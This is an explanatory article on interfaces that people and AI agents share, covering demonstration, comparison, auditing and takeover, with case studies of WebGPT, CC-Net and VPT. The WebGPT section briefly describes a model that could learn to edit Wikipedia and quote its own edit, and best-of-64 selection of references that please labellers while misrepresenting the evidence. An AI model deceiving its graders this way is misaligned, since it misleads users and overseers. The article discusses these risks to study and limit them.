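# Agent interfaces that people can also operate: demonstration, comparison and oversight in a shared action space

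## What it means for people and agents to share an interface

A shared interface is one that a person and an AI agent can each use to carry out the same task. An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets the model's output change something outside the model, such as a file, a web form or a program's settings. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the model from its harness (the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its requests) and from the environment in which the actions take effect. The interface belongs to the harness and the environment, so two agents built on the same model can have different interfaces.

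Some developers give the model the screen, mouse and keyboard that people already use. Others build a model-native interface, which uses whatever format a model handles well, such as compact text commands, whether or not a person could use it. A developer can also build a model-native interface and add a second front end for people. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a text browser built this way at OpenAI. Its front end shows people "essentially the same information" as the model receives and lets them take every valid action.

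The choice matters because a shared interface lets people show an agent how to do a task, compare their performance with the agent's, check its work step by step, and take over when it goes wrong.

### One small task, three records

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) opens with an everyday job that an agent can do in very different ways, renaming three tracks in the audio editor Audacity. Suppose all three tracks have the default name "Audio Track" and should be named Drums, Bass and Synth, from top to bottom, in the saved file.

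The task environment is the computer with Audacity running and the project open. An observation is what the agent or person receives at one step, such as a screenshot. The action space is the set of actions the interface allows at each step. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt, and a trace is the record of it shown to a person, often with the agent's stated reasons. A verifier is a program that checks whether the final state is correct. Here, it can open the saved project and compare the names and their order with the request.

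A graphical user interface (GUI) consists of the windows, menus and buttons that people work with mouse and keyboard. In the forthcoming Audacity 4, according to Audacity's *Audio Track Item*, a user double-clicks the track's name, types a new one and confirms it. A GUI agent does the same from screenshots. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for screen control by the company's Claude models, lists 17 actions, among them clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing a key and taking a screenshot. With made-up coordinates, the trace of the first renaming would look like this:

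```
[picture: three tracks, each named "Audio Track"]
double_click   (96, 142)
type           "Drums"
key            Return
[picture: top track named "Drums", the other two unchanged]
```

The coordinates are measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. Without the screenshot, nobody can tell whether (96, 142) is a track's name or its mute button.

On a command line, the user types lines of text and the computer runs them. Audacity has commands of this sort, which a person can put into a macro and which, as Audacity's *Scripting* explains, an outside Python or Perl program can also send. With the commands in Audacity's *Scripting Reference*, the whole job before saving takes six lines, and a seventh asks for the result:

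```
SelectTracks: Track=0 TrackCount=1 Mode=Set
SetTrackStatus: Name=Drums
SelectTracks: Track=1 TrackCount=1 Mode=Set
SetTrackStatus: Name=Bass
SelectTracks: Track=2 TrackCount=1 Mode=Set
SetTrackStatus: Name=Synth
GetInfo: Type=Tracks Format=JSON
```

This is shorter and entirely text, but a reader could easily misread it even though it is correct. The naming command acts on whatever tracks the user has selected, so the reader needs the line above it to know which track is named "Bass". According to Audacity's *Extra Menu*, track numbers start at 0, so "Track=1" is the middle track.

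An API (application programming interface) is a set of structured calls by which one program operates another without a screen. The Model Context Protocol, a specification for offering such calls to language models, has developers declare each tool with a name and a description of the arguments it accepts. If a developer had written a tool called `rename_track`, the central part of one call would be:

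```
"name": "rename_track",
"arguments": { "track": 0, "name": "Drums" }
```

Each line now contains the operation, the target and the new value, so the reader doesn't need a picture or the previous line to understand it. But the reader still has to trust the tool's name. A developer chose the name `rename_track`, and the code behind it might do something else, or do it badly. The protocol's specification therefore requires client programs to treat a tool's description of its behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server.

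A web page also has a DOM (document object model), a structured description of the elements behind what the browser displays. If the audio editor ran in a browser, an agent that received the DOM could get each track name as text, along with elements hidden from view. A person using the same page would have a different observation, even if both could press the same buttons.

### Demonstrating

A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces for a model to learn from. The plainest way to learn from it is behaviour cloning: train the model to predict the action the demonstrator took, given what was observed. In the notation of Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

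$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action at step $t$, the $o$'s are the observations up to and including that step, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to that action. If the person double-clicked the top track's name and the model gave that action a probability of one half, the step adds 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If the probability had been one in a hundred, the step would add 4.6. Training lowers the loss by raising the probabilities of the demonstrated actions.

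Both halves of the expression constrain the interface used for demonstration. The action $a_t$ must be one the model can take, or there is no probability to raise, and the observations must be the ones the model will have when it works alone. For this kind of learning, *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) requires the demonstrator and learner to have identical action spaces, and the same action in the same state to lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. This is very hard to achieve with robots because a human hand and a gripper work differently. It is far easier in software, where a person's click and an agent's click can be the same event.

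Demonstrations need translating when the person and the model have different action sets. If a sound engineer renames tracks with the mouse but the model has only `rename_track`, somebody must write a translator that turns "double-click, type Drums, press Return" into one call. The translator has to work out from the screen which track was under the pointer. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. *Hand2Robot* (2026) gives two examples from household tasks. A person may start with their hands outside the robot's reach, which the robot can't copy, or may pause before touching an object, which it doesn't need to copy. Similarly, the engineer might drag the Synth track to the top and back while thinking, and the translator has to decide whether that was part of the job. If the model has no call for moving tracks, the translator has to leave the drag out, but then it also can't translate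 any demonstration in which moving a track was necessary.

Some recordings contain no actions. A screen video, for example, shows the name change but not the keystrokes. Baker and colleagues use a second model to infer each action from the frames before and after it, and then clone the inferred actions. *Experimental and causal view on information integration in autonomous agents* (2016) relays two terms that help distinguish the problems with these recordings. The record mapping concerns which parts of a demonstration the recording captures, and this is where the screen video fails. The embodiment mapping concerns whether the learner can carry out the recorded actions directly or needs a translation first, which is the problem with the mouse recording.

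A mismatch in information is harder to notice, because training still runs and the loss still falls. In a variant of the task, the instruction is to name each of the three tracks after its instrument, but the tracks come in random order and their waveforms on the screen give no clue. The engineer plays each track, hears the instrument and types its name, while the model receives only screenshots. Across many demonstrations, the top track is drums, bass or synth equally often, so the model that best fits the data gives each name a probability of one third. After typing the first name, it has to guess between the remaining two for the next track, so it gets all three right one time in six. More demonstrations will not help, since the loss on the names cannot fall below log 6, about 1.8 per project.

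Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general version. A learner that imitates a better-informed teacher ends up with the average of the teacher's behaviour over all the situations the learner cannot tell apart. That average can do harm, as one of their examples shows. An agent faces four doors. One gives 1 point but needs a code that the agent must find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two lose 2 points. The teacher knows which door gives 2 points and always opens it. The imitator doesn't know, so it learns to pick among those three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, when it could have scored 1 by finding the code.

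The teacher in that example never touches the code, which is a separate problem. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* that an expert who already sees everything will not demonstrate the information-gathering that the learner needs. Audacity can display a track as a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, which might well be enough to tell a bass from a drum kit. An engineer who can hear has no reason to open it, so the step that would help the model is missing from every recording. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes the same problem in driving, where the driver hears car horns but the learner has only visual data.

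Weihs and colleagues propose imitating the teacher where the learner could in principle reproduce the teacher's choice, and training on rewards elsewhere. A shared interface instead addresses the cause by giving the teacher and the learner the same observations. If the engineer's speakers are turned off, the engineer will open the spectrogram. But an engineer who remembers from the recording session which microphone fed which track still knows something that no observation contains.

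### Comparing

A comparison is a judgement of which of two attempts at the same task is better. The judge does not need to take any actions, but does need the same information about both attempts, in the same form. If one attempt is shown with screenshots and the other as a list of commands, the judge may prefer one for its format rather than its quality.

A human baseline measures how well and how fast people do the tasks on which agents are tested. Suppose an engineer takes half a minute to rename the three tracks with a mouse, and an agent takes two seconds with `rename_track`. The difference reflects their tools as well as their abilities. To compare only their abilities, the test must give both the same information, actions, goal, starting state and verifier.

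Comparing interfaces requires varying the available actions while keeping everything else the same, as Zhou and colleagues did in their benchmark. They rewrote the instructions to describe only the outcome, because directions about which menu to open would favour the agent using the screen. They also barred the screen agents from opening a terminal, a window for typed commands. Anyone with a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal like any other window, so "the same mouse and keyboard" allows more actions than the phrase suggests. A human baseline is fair only if the people are also barred from opening a terminal.

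### Auditing and taking over

To audit a trajectory, a person needs the information the agent had at each step and the action it chose. Extra information does no harm in an audit, and the auditor should often have some, such as the saved project as well as the agent's last screenshot. The auditor doesn't need to be able to take the agent's actions. For example, a person can check every line of the command record above without being able to type any of the commands.

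Takeover means that a person assumes control partway through a task, using the same interface as the agent. The person doesn't need exactly the same actions as the agent, but needs enough to stop it, undo its mistakes and finish the task from wherever it has got to. The person must also be working on the same state. If the agent renames the first track in an open Audacity window, a person can rename the second in that window. PyPI's *Audacity CLI*, a package for editing audio by typed commands, keeps its tracks and labels in its own project file, so a person taking over would have to continue with typed commands or first move the work to another program.

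Takeovers also provide new demonstrations. A model trained to copy demonstrations can make one wrong move and land in a state that no demonstrator visited, where its training gives it little guidance. Weihs and colleagues mention an established remedy, DAgger (data aggregation), which asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches by itself. A person who takes over through a shared interface supplies this kind of data in the model's own action space.

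### Operating, understanding and keeping up

A person who can use an interface cannot necessarily supervise an agent on it. A shared interface guarantees that a person can operate it, but not that they can understand the record it leaves, or understand it in time to make a difference. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

Anyone can double-click at (96, 142), but a page of such coordinates is unreadable without pictures. An auditor may be able to follow a log of API calls but lack the credentials to make those calls. Even when a trace is complete and readable, a reviewer must understand the task to judge it. Someone who does not know that the mix engineer expects the drums on top will approve the wrong track order.

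A reviewer may be too slow to check every step an agent takes. If an agent acts every two seconds and a careful reviewer needs ten seconds per step, then after ten minutes the agent has taken 300 steps and the reviewer has checked 60. A second agent doubles the number of steps to review. The agent may also send its actions in groups. Anthropic's documentation describes batches in which the model requests a click, some typing and a screenshot together. It advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to place the check before each action runs, because one batch can complete a multistep action. But asking for approval at every step also causes problems. Zhu and Cai list approval requests that come too often, are too technical, or arrive after the meaningful decision, and they note that people get used to the requests and approve them without scrutiny.

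How late a reviewer can catch an agent's mistake depends on the action. Audacity can undo a renaming, so a reviewer who notices an hour later that the agent swapped the names of the Bass and Synth tracks can still fix them with little harm done. If the agent has already exported the tracks under those names and sent them to a client, the reviewer can't take them back, even with an equally clear record of what the agent did.

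## WebGPT: a text browser with a second front end for people

In December 2021 OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that looked things up on the web before answering a question. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and each needed an answer of about a paragraph. GPT-3 could not use the text browser without training, because it did not know what a valid command looked like. People had to demonstrate how to use the browser, so Nakano and colleagues built it to work for people too.

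### What the model received and what it could do

For the model, the browser consisted entirely of text. Before each action, a program wrote out a fresh description of where things stood. The paper gives an example from four actions into a search about crows, shortened here, with most of the wording summarised in square brackets:

```
Question:      [how to get the local crows to bring presents]
Quotes:        [one passage, from a page about presents from crows]
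Past actions:  Search [the query]
               Click [the page about presents from crows]
               Quote
               Back
Title:         [search results for the query]
Scrollbar:     0 - 11
Text:          [two results, each with a numbered link and a few lines]
Actions left:  96
Next action:
```

The model had to reply with one command from a short list:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
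| `Search <query>` | Sends the query to Microsoft's Bing and shows the results |
| `Clicked on link <number>` | Opens the page behind that link |
| `Find in page: <text>` | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| `Quote: <text>` | Saves the passage as a reference, if the page contains it |
| `Scrolled down <1, 2, 3>`, `Scrolled up <1, 2, 3>` | Moves by that many steps |
| `Top`, `Back` | Goes to the top of the page, or to the previous page |
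| `End: Answer` | Stops browsing and begins the answer |
| `End: <Nonsense, Controversial>` | Stops without answering |

If the model wrote anything else, the program ignored it but still counted it toward the action limit, which was 100 in the tests. When the model opened a page, the program reduced it to plain text, numbered the links and replaced each picture with its caption, if it had one. It also removed links to Reddit and Quora, where the model might have found answers to copy.

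Once browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the passages it had quoted. It no longer had access to anything it had read but not quoted.

### The front end for people

People recorded their demonstrations in a graphical version of the same browser. It generally gave them the same information and actions as the model. A demonstrator therefore couldn't base a choice on a photograph when the model got only a caption, or fill in a form, because the model had no command for that. The browser saved a person's click on a link as the command the model would have had to write, so behaviour cloning could use the demonstrations without translating them.

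Nakano and colleagues made two deliberate exceptions. First, they added the list of past actions to the model's text, because each description replaced the one before it and the model otherwise had no record of what it had already tried. They left the list off the person's screen because people remember what they have just done.

This closes only part of the gap, because a demonstrator who remembers more than the model causes the same problem as one who sees more. Suppose a demonstrator opens a page about feeding crows, reads to the end, finds nothing about gifts and goes back without quoting. The demonstrator still knows what the page said, but the model's only record of the visit is a line for the click and a line for the return. If the demonstrator's next search uses the name of a food from the page, the model must learn to produce that name from a description that doesn't contain it.

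The second exception is scrolling. The model could scroll two or three steps with a single command, which saves actions. People are used to scrolling one step at a time, so their front end offered only single steps, and the program later merged repeated steps into longer ones. The merged command leads to the same place on the page, but it leaves out the person's decisions to keep scrolling after looking at each new stretch of text. The merged record therefore trains the model to choose `Scrolled down 3` before it has received any of that text.

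### About 5,100 hours of work

Contractors produced 6,209 demonstrations, which took around 15 minutes each, and 21,548 comparisons, which took around 10 minutes each. That is about 1,550 hours of demonstrating and 3,590 hours of comparing. Most of the 56 contractors had at least an undergraduate degree, and OpenAI paid them by the hour. Five of them supplied about half of the data, so the human preferences in this project are largely those of five people.

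Contractors could compare answers without using the browser. They read two answers to the same question, each with its quoted passages, and could rate each source's trustworthiness and mark which claims had support. They then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Under the instructions, they judged claims by whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported them. They did not have to find out for themselves whether the claims were true, because Nakano and colleagues thought that would be difficult and subjective.

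For most of the project, contractors had to complete the whole procedure only one time in ten, and otherwise had to give only an overall verdict. Training used only that verdict, reduced to better, worse or equal. Nakano and colleagues also tried using some of the finer annotations, but this brought no significant improvement. Two contractors judging the same pair of answers agreed 73% of the time.

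### From demonstrations and comparisons to a trained model

In the first step, behaviour cloning, GPT-3 learned to predict the demonstrators' commands. This was enough to teach it to browse, but cloning trains a model to imitate the demonstrators whether or not they did well.

The comparisons supplied a measure of quality. From about 16,000 of them, Nakano and colleagues trained a reward model, a second network that takes a question and an answer with its references and returns a number, $r$. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the probability that a labeller (a contractor doing comparisons) will prefer the first:

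$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the labellers' verdicts, with ties counting as 50%.

The team then used the reward model in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the model browses and answers, the reward model scores the answer, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The reward model only approximates the labellers' judgments, so training hard against it can produce answers that score well but aren't good. A penalty for departing from the cloned model's behaviour limits this problem.

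Best-of-64 sampling needs no further training. The model attempts the same question 64 times, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring answer. Labellers preferred these answers to the plain clone's 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning alone. Combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why sampling did better, one of which is that the web is unpredictable. With many attempts, the system can visit far more sites and judge with hindsight which were useful. The drawback is that one answer can take up to 64 browsing sessions.

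On the reward model's scale, a 68% preference is a lead of about 0.75 points. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the clone's score by about 0.13 points. At that rate, cloning alone would have needed nearly six more doublings to gain as much, or over 50 times as many demonstrations and more than 80,000 hours of human browsing. The trend might well have flattened long before that.

### Better than the demonstrators

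In the main test, Nakano and colleagues compared answers from the largest model, using best-of-64 sampling, with answers from its demonstrators on questions held out from training. Labellers preferred the model's answer 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. They preferred the model's answer to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time.

The Reddit figure is more impressive but harder to interpret. Reddit answers seldom cite anything, so the team stripped the references from the model's answers, hired new contractors and gave them only brief instructions. The contractors had to check facts with a search engine, which often takes expertise, and with such brief instructions, it is unclear what criteria they used. The model's answers also differed in style from the Reddit ones, so the contractors might have been able to tell which were which. Reddit users had a somewhat different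 task, because people go to ELI5 for original, simplified explanations, and many questions there get only a few low-effort answers.

The comparison with demonstrators avoids most of this because both sides used the same browser, gave references in the same form and worked towards very similar criteria. Labellers couldn't have preferred one side for having a better search engine or for being the only one to cite its sources.

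The comparison still favored the system in two ways. The demonstrator answered once, while the system made 64 attempts and a reward model picked the best. The reward model was also trained on human judgments collected by the same procedure as the final test, so the system was tuned to its graders more directly than any demonstrator was.

A perfect copy of the demonstrators would win against them 50% of the time. Nakano and colleagues allow that an imitator might do slightly better by being less noisy. If one demonstrator in ten misreads a page, each in a different way, a model that usually takes the most common action will avoid most of those slips. The paper's figures suggest that the clone did worse than the demonstrators. If the best-of-64 answers beat the clone's 68% of the time and the demonstrators' 56% of the time, the formula above puts the clone about half a point below the demonstrators,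 so it would win against them about 37% of the time. This estimate is rough because it assumes that results from two separate tests fit on one scale, but it agrees with OpenAI's announcement, in which the company credits human feedback for the lead over the demonstrators.

The model did not keep this lead on unfamiliar questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. This was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked about wishes made in dreams, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

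### Checking the answers

Nakano and colleagues made the model collect references mainly to help the labellers. Judging whether a given passage supports a claim is much easier than judging whether an arbitrary claim is true, and labellers agree more often about support than about truth. A person can also inspect the entire browsing process, because the model acts through a short list of readable commands, whereas nobody can inspect how GPT-3 reaches an answer from memory in this way.

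Labellers still found subtle hallucinations hard to spot, so Nakano and colleagues did not directly test their belief that WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3. The remaining errors were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources. These are particularly easy to overlook because the source is real and relevant, and the answer departs from it only slightly.

The labellers' task did not use the full browsing record either. They judged an answer by the passages the model quoted, and the instructions did not ask them to retrace the browsing. If the model opened a page that contradicted its answer and moved on, that page would appear in the record but not in the references. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure rewards picking references that labellers will find convincing, even when these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Best-of-64 sampling strengthens this effect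 because it selects the answer most likely to please a labeller from 64 candidates.

OpenAI saw early signs of the problem in the model's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. In a small experiment, they wrote sceptical, neutral and affirming versions of a question about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. The affirming versions, such as one asking how to learn to use more than 10% of your brain, seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often, though 60 questions are too few to settle it. OpenAI expected that citing sources would eventually not be enough, and hoped to use debate, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim.

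Later research on ordinary users gives reason to take the problem seriously. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from search-equipped models. Users favoured answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the link between citations and votes was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) as for supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, but *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 303 people. Citations raised trust even when they were attached at random, though by a smaller amount. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any.

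Researchers judging scientific answers are harder to impress. They vote on answers to questions about scientific literature on the site *SciArena* (2025), where irrelevant or contradicting citations counted against an answer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of those votes and found a slight preference for more varied sources but fewer citations overall.

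Subtle errors are still difficult for experts. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The claims included hidden test items with known answers, about four in five of which contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the test items right. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly strong AI checkers, they got 90.9% right, though some of that gain may come from seeing the same claims again. The specialists did not just defer to the AI, since they rejected a wrong AI verdict on 13.3% of the items and gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one on only 2.8%.

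Developers of search agents now rely much less on people for demonstrations and grading. OpenAI trained the model for *deep research* (2025) to search, click and scroll through reinforcement learning, with another model grading its answers. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent without human annotation, using synthetic tasks, a teacher model's trajectories and automatic checks of the agent's facts. *HybridResearcher* (2026) decides each reward by a majority of five votes from a model judge.

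Model judges can also be swayed by an answer's citations. The four judges that Hou and colleagues tested could not open the cited sources, yet they favoured answers with more varied citations several times as strongly as the researchers did.

### Limiting the actions

WebGPT had access to the live web in both training and use, but its commands only let it search with Bing and follow existing links. Nakano and colleagues explain that a model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia and then quote its own edit as a reliable-looking reference. The model could learn this without a demonstration. If it happened to try it during reinforcement learning and the answer scored well, training would make it more likely to do it again. Choosing well-behaved demonstrators therefore doesn't rule out such behaviour, but leaving forms out of the action space does, as long as the model can't get around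 the restriction.

Nakano and colleagues thought WebGPT far too weak to do that and rated the risk as very low. They added that developers should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving more capable models web access, even during training. OpenAI also pointed out that just following a link can have side effects.

A browser without forms is enough to answer questions, but neither the model nor a person can use it to book a train, send a message or edit Wikipedia. An agent with a mouse and keyboard can do all three.

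## Mouse and keyboard as the common action space: MiniWoB++ and Minecraft

The idea of training agents on people's clicks and keystrokes is older than WebGPT. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) proposed a platform on which agents would carry out web tasks with a mouse and keyboard. Crowdworkers wrote tasks as questions and demonstrated how to answer them on real websites. Because websites change, the platform stored the traffic between site and browser so agents could practise on an offline copy.

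The project also produced MiniWoB, a set of small artificial web pages. Each page comes with an instruction, such as clicking a certain button or booking a certain flight, and a program scores the result. The project gathered only 17 hours of demonstrations, and agents that learned by behaviour cloning alone solved 5% more tasks than agents acting at random. Other researchers then made the actions easier. Several later agents could only click on elements in the DOM or type preset text into them, as Shaw, Joshi and colleagues recount in *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023).

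### CC-Net: 77 people and an agent in one browser

Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues at DeepMind kept the mouse and keyboard and collected far more data in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022). On MiniWoB++, an extended set of 104 tasks, 77 people recorded more than 2.4 million demonstrations over about 6,300 hours, an average of under ten seconds each.

Earlier agents had controlled the browser from code with Selenium, a tool in which mouse dragging is hard to implement. Humphreys and colleagues instead connected their environment to X11, the software that handles the screen, mouse and keyboard on many Linux computers. People and agents both sent their input through X11, so their drags reached the browser in the same form.

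WebGPT's short list of commands limited what it could do on the web. A mouse can click on anything the screen shows, so Humphreys and colleagues restricted the browser instead. They ran it in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine, and routed its network traffic through a program that controlled which content it could reach. These restrictions protected the machine from both the agent and the human demonstrators.

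The agent, CC-Net, received a small screenshot, the instruction and a list of the page's elements taken from the DOM. It then chose one of ten types of action, such as moving the mouse, pressing a button or pressing a key, and placed the pointer on a 51-by-51 grid. Unlike people, it could also enter a whole piece of text in one action by choosing from a list that came with the task.

CC-Net learned by behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning at the same time, weighted equally. With a thousandth of the demonstrations, about six hours' worth, the agent soon overfitted to them and did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. Its performance kept rising as the dataset grew to full size. The weak 2017 results fit this pattern, since 17 hours of demonstrations is near the bottom of the range.

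Humphreys and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each task. With the same amount of practice per task, the single agent trained on all 104 tasks did much better than these specialists. Ticking a box or typing in a field takes the same inputs on every page, so practice on one task can help with another. The joint agent had 104 times as much practice in total as each specialist, but no more than all the specialists combined.

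Averaged over all tasks, CC-Net scored as well as people. On most tasks both were nearly perfect, but a few of the scores differ greatly (1 is a perfect result):

| Task | People | CC-Net | Cloning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Click on moving items | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Repeat a sequence of button presses | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Find and delete a file by typed commands | 0.88 | -0.01 | 0.00 |
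| Type out distorted letters | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

Timing largely explains two of these gaps. People usually missed the moving items, most likely because network delay made their input arrive late. CC-Net observed the screen only about twice a second, so it often failed to see one of the button presses it was supposed to repeat. The averages therefore partly reflect people's network connection and how often CC-Net received a new image.

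### What the agent received, and what it could do

Humphreys and colleagues tested CC-Net's design with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system. They could do only one training run per version, so small differences between versions mean little.

Removing the list of DOM elements, which contained the page's text, had the largest effect, lowering performance by 75%. Removing the screenshot did much less harm. Even when a task showed shapes drawn on a canvas, the DOM contained a clean description of them. CC-Net used the same controls as people, but it relied on information that people never received in that form.

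This is the reverse of the problem with WebGPT's demonstrators, who remembered things that the model could not. CC-Net could imitate its demonstrators because it had the page's text as well as the picture they worked from. The extra information matters more when comparing CC-Net with people. In the task with distorted letters, a person has to decipher the picture, while CC-Net received the letters as plain text. It still did worse than people on that task.

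Another ablation replaced the mouse and keyboard with actions applied directly to a chosen page element. The agent performed worse, even though it could now click a button without moving a pointer to it. The comparison was uneven because the demonstrations consisted of mouse and keyboard inputs, many of which had no counterpart in the new action set. Training skipped those steps, but the remaining ones still pushed the agent towards behaviour that suited a mouse. Humphreys and colleagues also had not tuned the agent for the new actions. The test would have been fairer if they had translated each recorded click into a click on the element under the pointer.

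Some of the loss did come from the actions themselves. An agent that can only click on whole elements cannot drag, highlight text or click on a particular point in a drawing, which some tasks require. Humphreys and colleagues also tried adding the element actions to the mouse and keyboard, but performance did not improve. That version could do everything the original could, but the demonstrations contained no examples of the added actions.

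A third ablation removed the list of ready-made text. CC-Net then filled in forms by highlighting words in the instruction and dragging them into the right box, a method it had learned from the demonstrators. It could hardly have copied this method if it had acted through Selenium instead of a mouse and keyboard.

Demonstrations recorded through one mouse-and-keyboard interface can be hard to reuse in another. Shaw and colleagues at Google later wanted to reuse the DeepMind demonstrations for their agent, Pix2Act, which also used a mouse and keyboard, but through Selenium. They could support only 59 of the 104 tasks. They left out tasks that involved scrolling, because a person might turn the wheel or drag the scroll bar, and neither was easy to convert. Tasks in which people copied text by dragging it were also a problem. On the remaining tasks, they converted 81% of the successful demonstrations.

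Pix2Act, which received only screenshots, scored 96.2 out of 100 on the 59 tasks, better than the human crowdworkers and about level with CC-Net using the DOM. The main reason was earlier training in which the model learned to predict a simplified version of a page's code from a picture of the page. With behaviour cloning alone, it scored 66.5 with this earlier training and 17.1 without it. CC-Net therefore depended on the DOM largely because it read screens poorly, and a model that reads them well can do these tasks with the same kind of observation as a person.

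### VPT: recovering the actions from video

DeepMind had to pay people for every hour of demonstration. For VPT, published a few months later, OpenAI needed far more hours than it could reasonably buy, and took them from videos of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools and buildings. The videos contain no record of the players' inputs, so Baker and colleagues first had to recover them.

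They began by paying contractors $20 an hour to play with a recorder running. The recorder stored the picture, the keys and the mouse movements 20 times a second. With 1,962 hours of these recordings, Baker and colleagues trained the model that infers actions from the surrounding frames, called an inverse dynamics model. It differs from an agent in the observations it may use:

$$\text{agent: } \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t) \qquad \text{inverse dynamics model: } p(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_T)$$

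The agent has to choose action $a_t$ from the frames up to time $t$, while the inverse dynamics model sees the whole clip, up to frame $T$, including what happens after the action. A player standing in front of a tree might chop it down, walk around it or open their inventory, and the earlier frames may not show which they will do. If the next frame shows the inventory open, the player pressed E. A model that knows how the game works can infer this keypress without knowing what the player wants, but it would need to know that to predict the keypress.

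This made the inverse dynamics model about a hundred times as data-efficient as a behaviour-cloning model trained on the same recordings. The inverse dynamics model processed clips of 128 frames, a little over six seconds, and Baker and colleagues kept only its predictions for the middle 64, where it had frames on both sides. On contractor recordings held out from training, it predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. The online videos had no record of the true inputs to check its predictions against.

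Next, Baker and colleagues found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online. They excluded videos from consoles and phones, where players use other controls. They also excluded other game modes and footage overlaid with logos or the player's face, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled every frame with an action, and a new model was trained on the labelled video by behaviour cloning. Paying contractors to record 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million at the same rate. The contractor recordings used to train the inverse dynamics model cost about $40,000, and later tests suggested that $2,000 worth would have been enough.

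The cloned model could chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and make a crafting table, the workbench that players need for most tools. But in an hour of play it made 0.19 crafting tables on average, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, raised the model's average considerably. After fine-tuning to imitate contractors building simple houses, the model also made wooden and stone tools.

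Baker and colleagues' hardest goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. They fine-tuned the model for this first on videos of the early game and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded each item on the way to the pickaxe. They also penalised the model for moving too far from the cloned model's behaviour, because without the penalty it lost skills needed later while it practised the ones rewarded early.

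The final model made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of its games, compared with 57% for contractors given the same goal. It found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 15% for the contractors. People were still much better at the final step: they got the diamond pickaxe in 12% of games, and the model did in 2.5%.

### Why the videos required human controls

The recovered actions were useful because the model could take the same actions itself. In the videos, players make a pickaxe by opening a window and dragging pieces of wood and stone into a grid. If OpenAI had given the model a command that made a pickaxe in one step, the recorded actions would have had to be translated into that command, like the engineer's mouse movements in Audacity. The model would also have skipped the window when it played, so video frames showing the open window would have matched nothing it encountered in its own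 play.

The model's interface still differed from a human player's. It received images of 128 by 128 pixels, much coarser than a player's screen. It also received no sound, so it had no cue when a player turned round at the noise of a zombie. It could not type freely, so it could not search the game's recipe book by name, though it could browse the book with the mouse, as many players do.

### The cost of exploring with human controls

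To get a log from a tree in Minecraft, a player holds down the mouse button for three seconds. At 20 actions a second, that is 60 attack actions in a row, and if the player lets go early, the tree recovers. Baker and colleagues consider an agent that already faces the tree and attacks at random half the time. Its chance of completing the sequence on a given try is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}150{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

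If the agent kept facing the tree and never stopped, it would need about 3.7 billion years on average to get its first log. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the agent sometimes produces, so it has nothing to strengthen here. When Baker and colleagues trained a model from scratch this way, it never learned to collect logs reliably, though it sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, which is much quicker.

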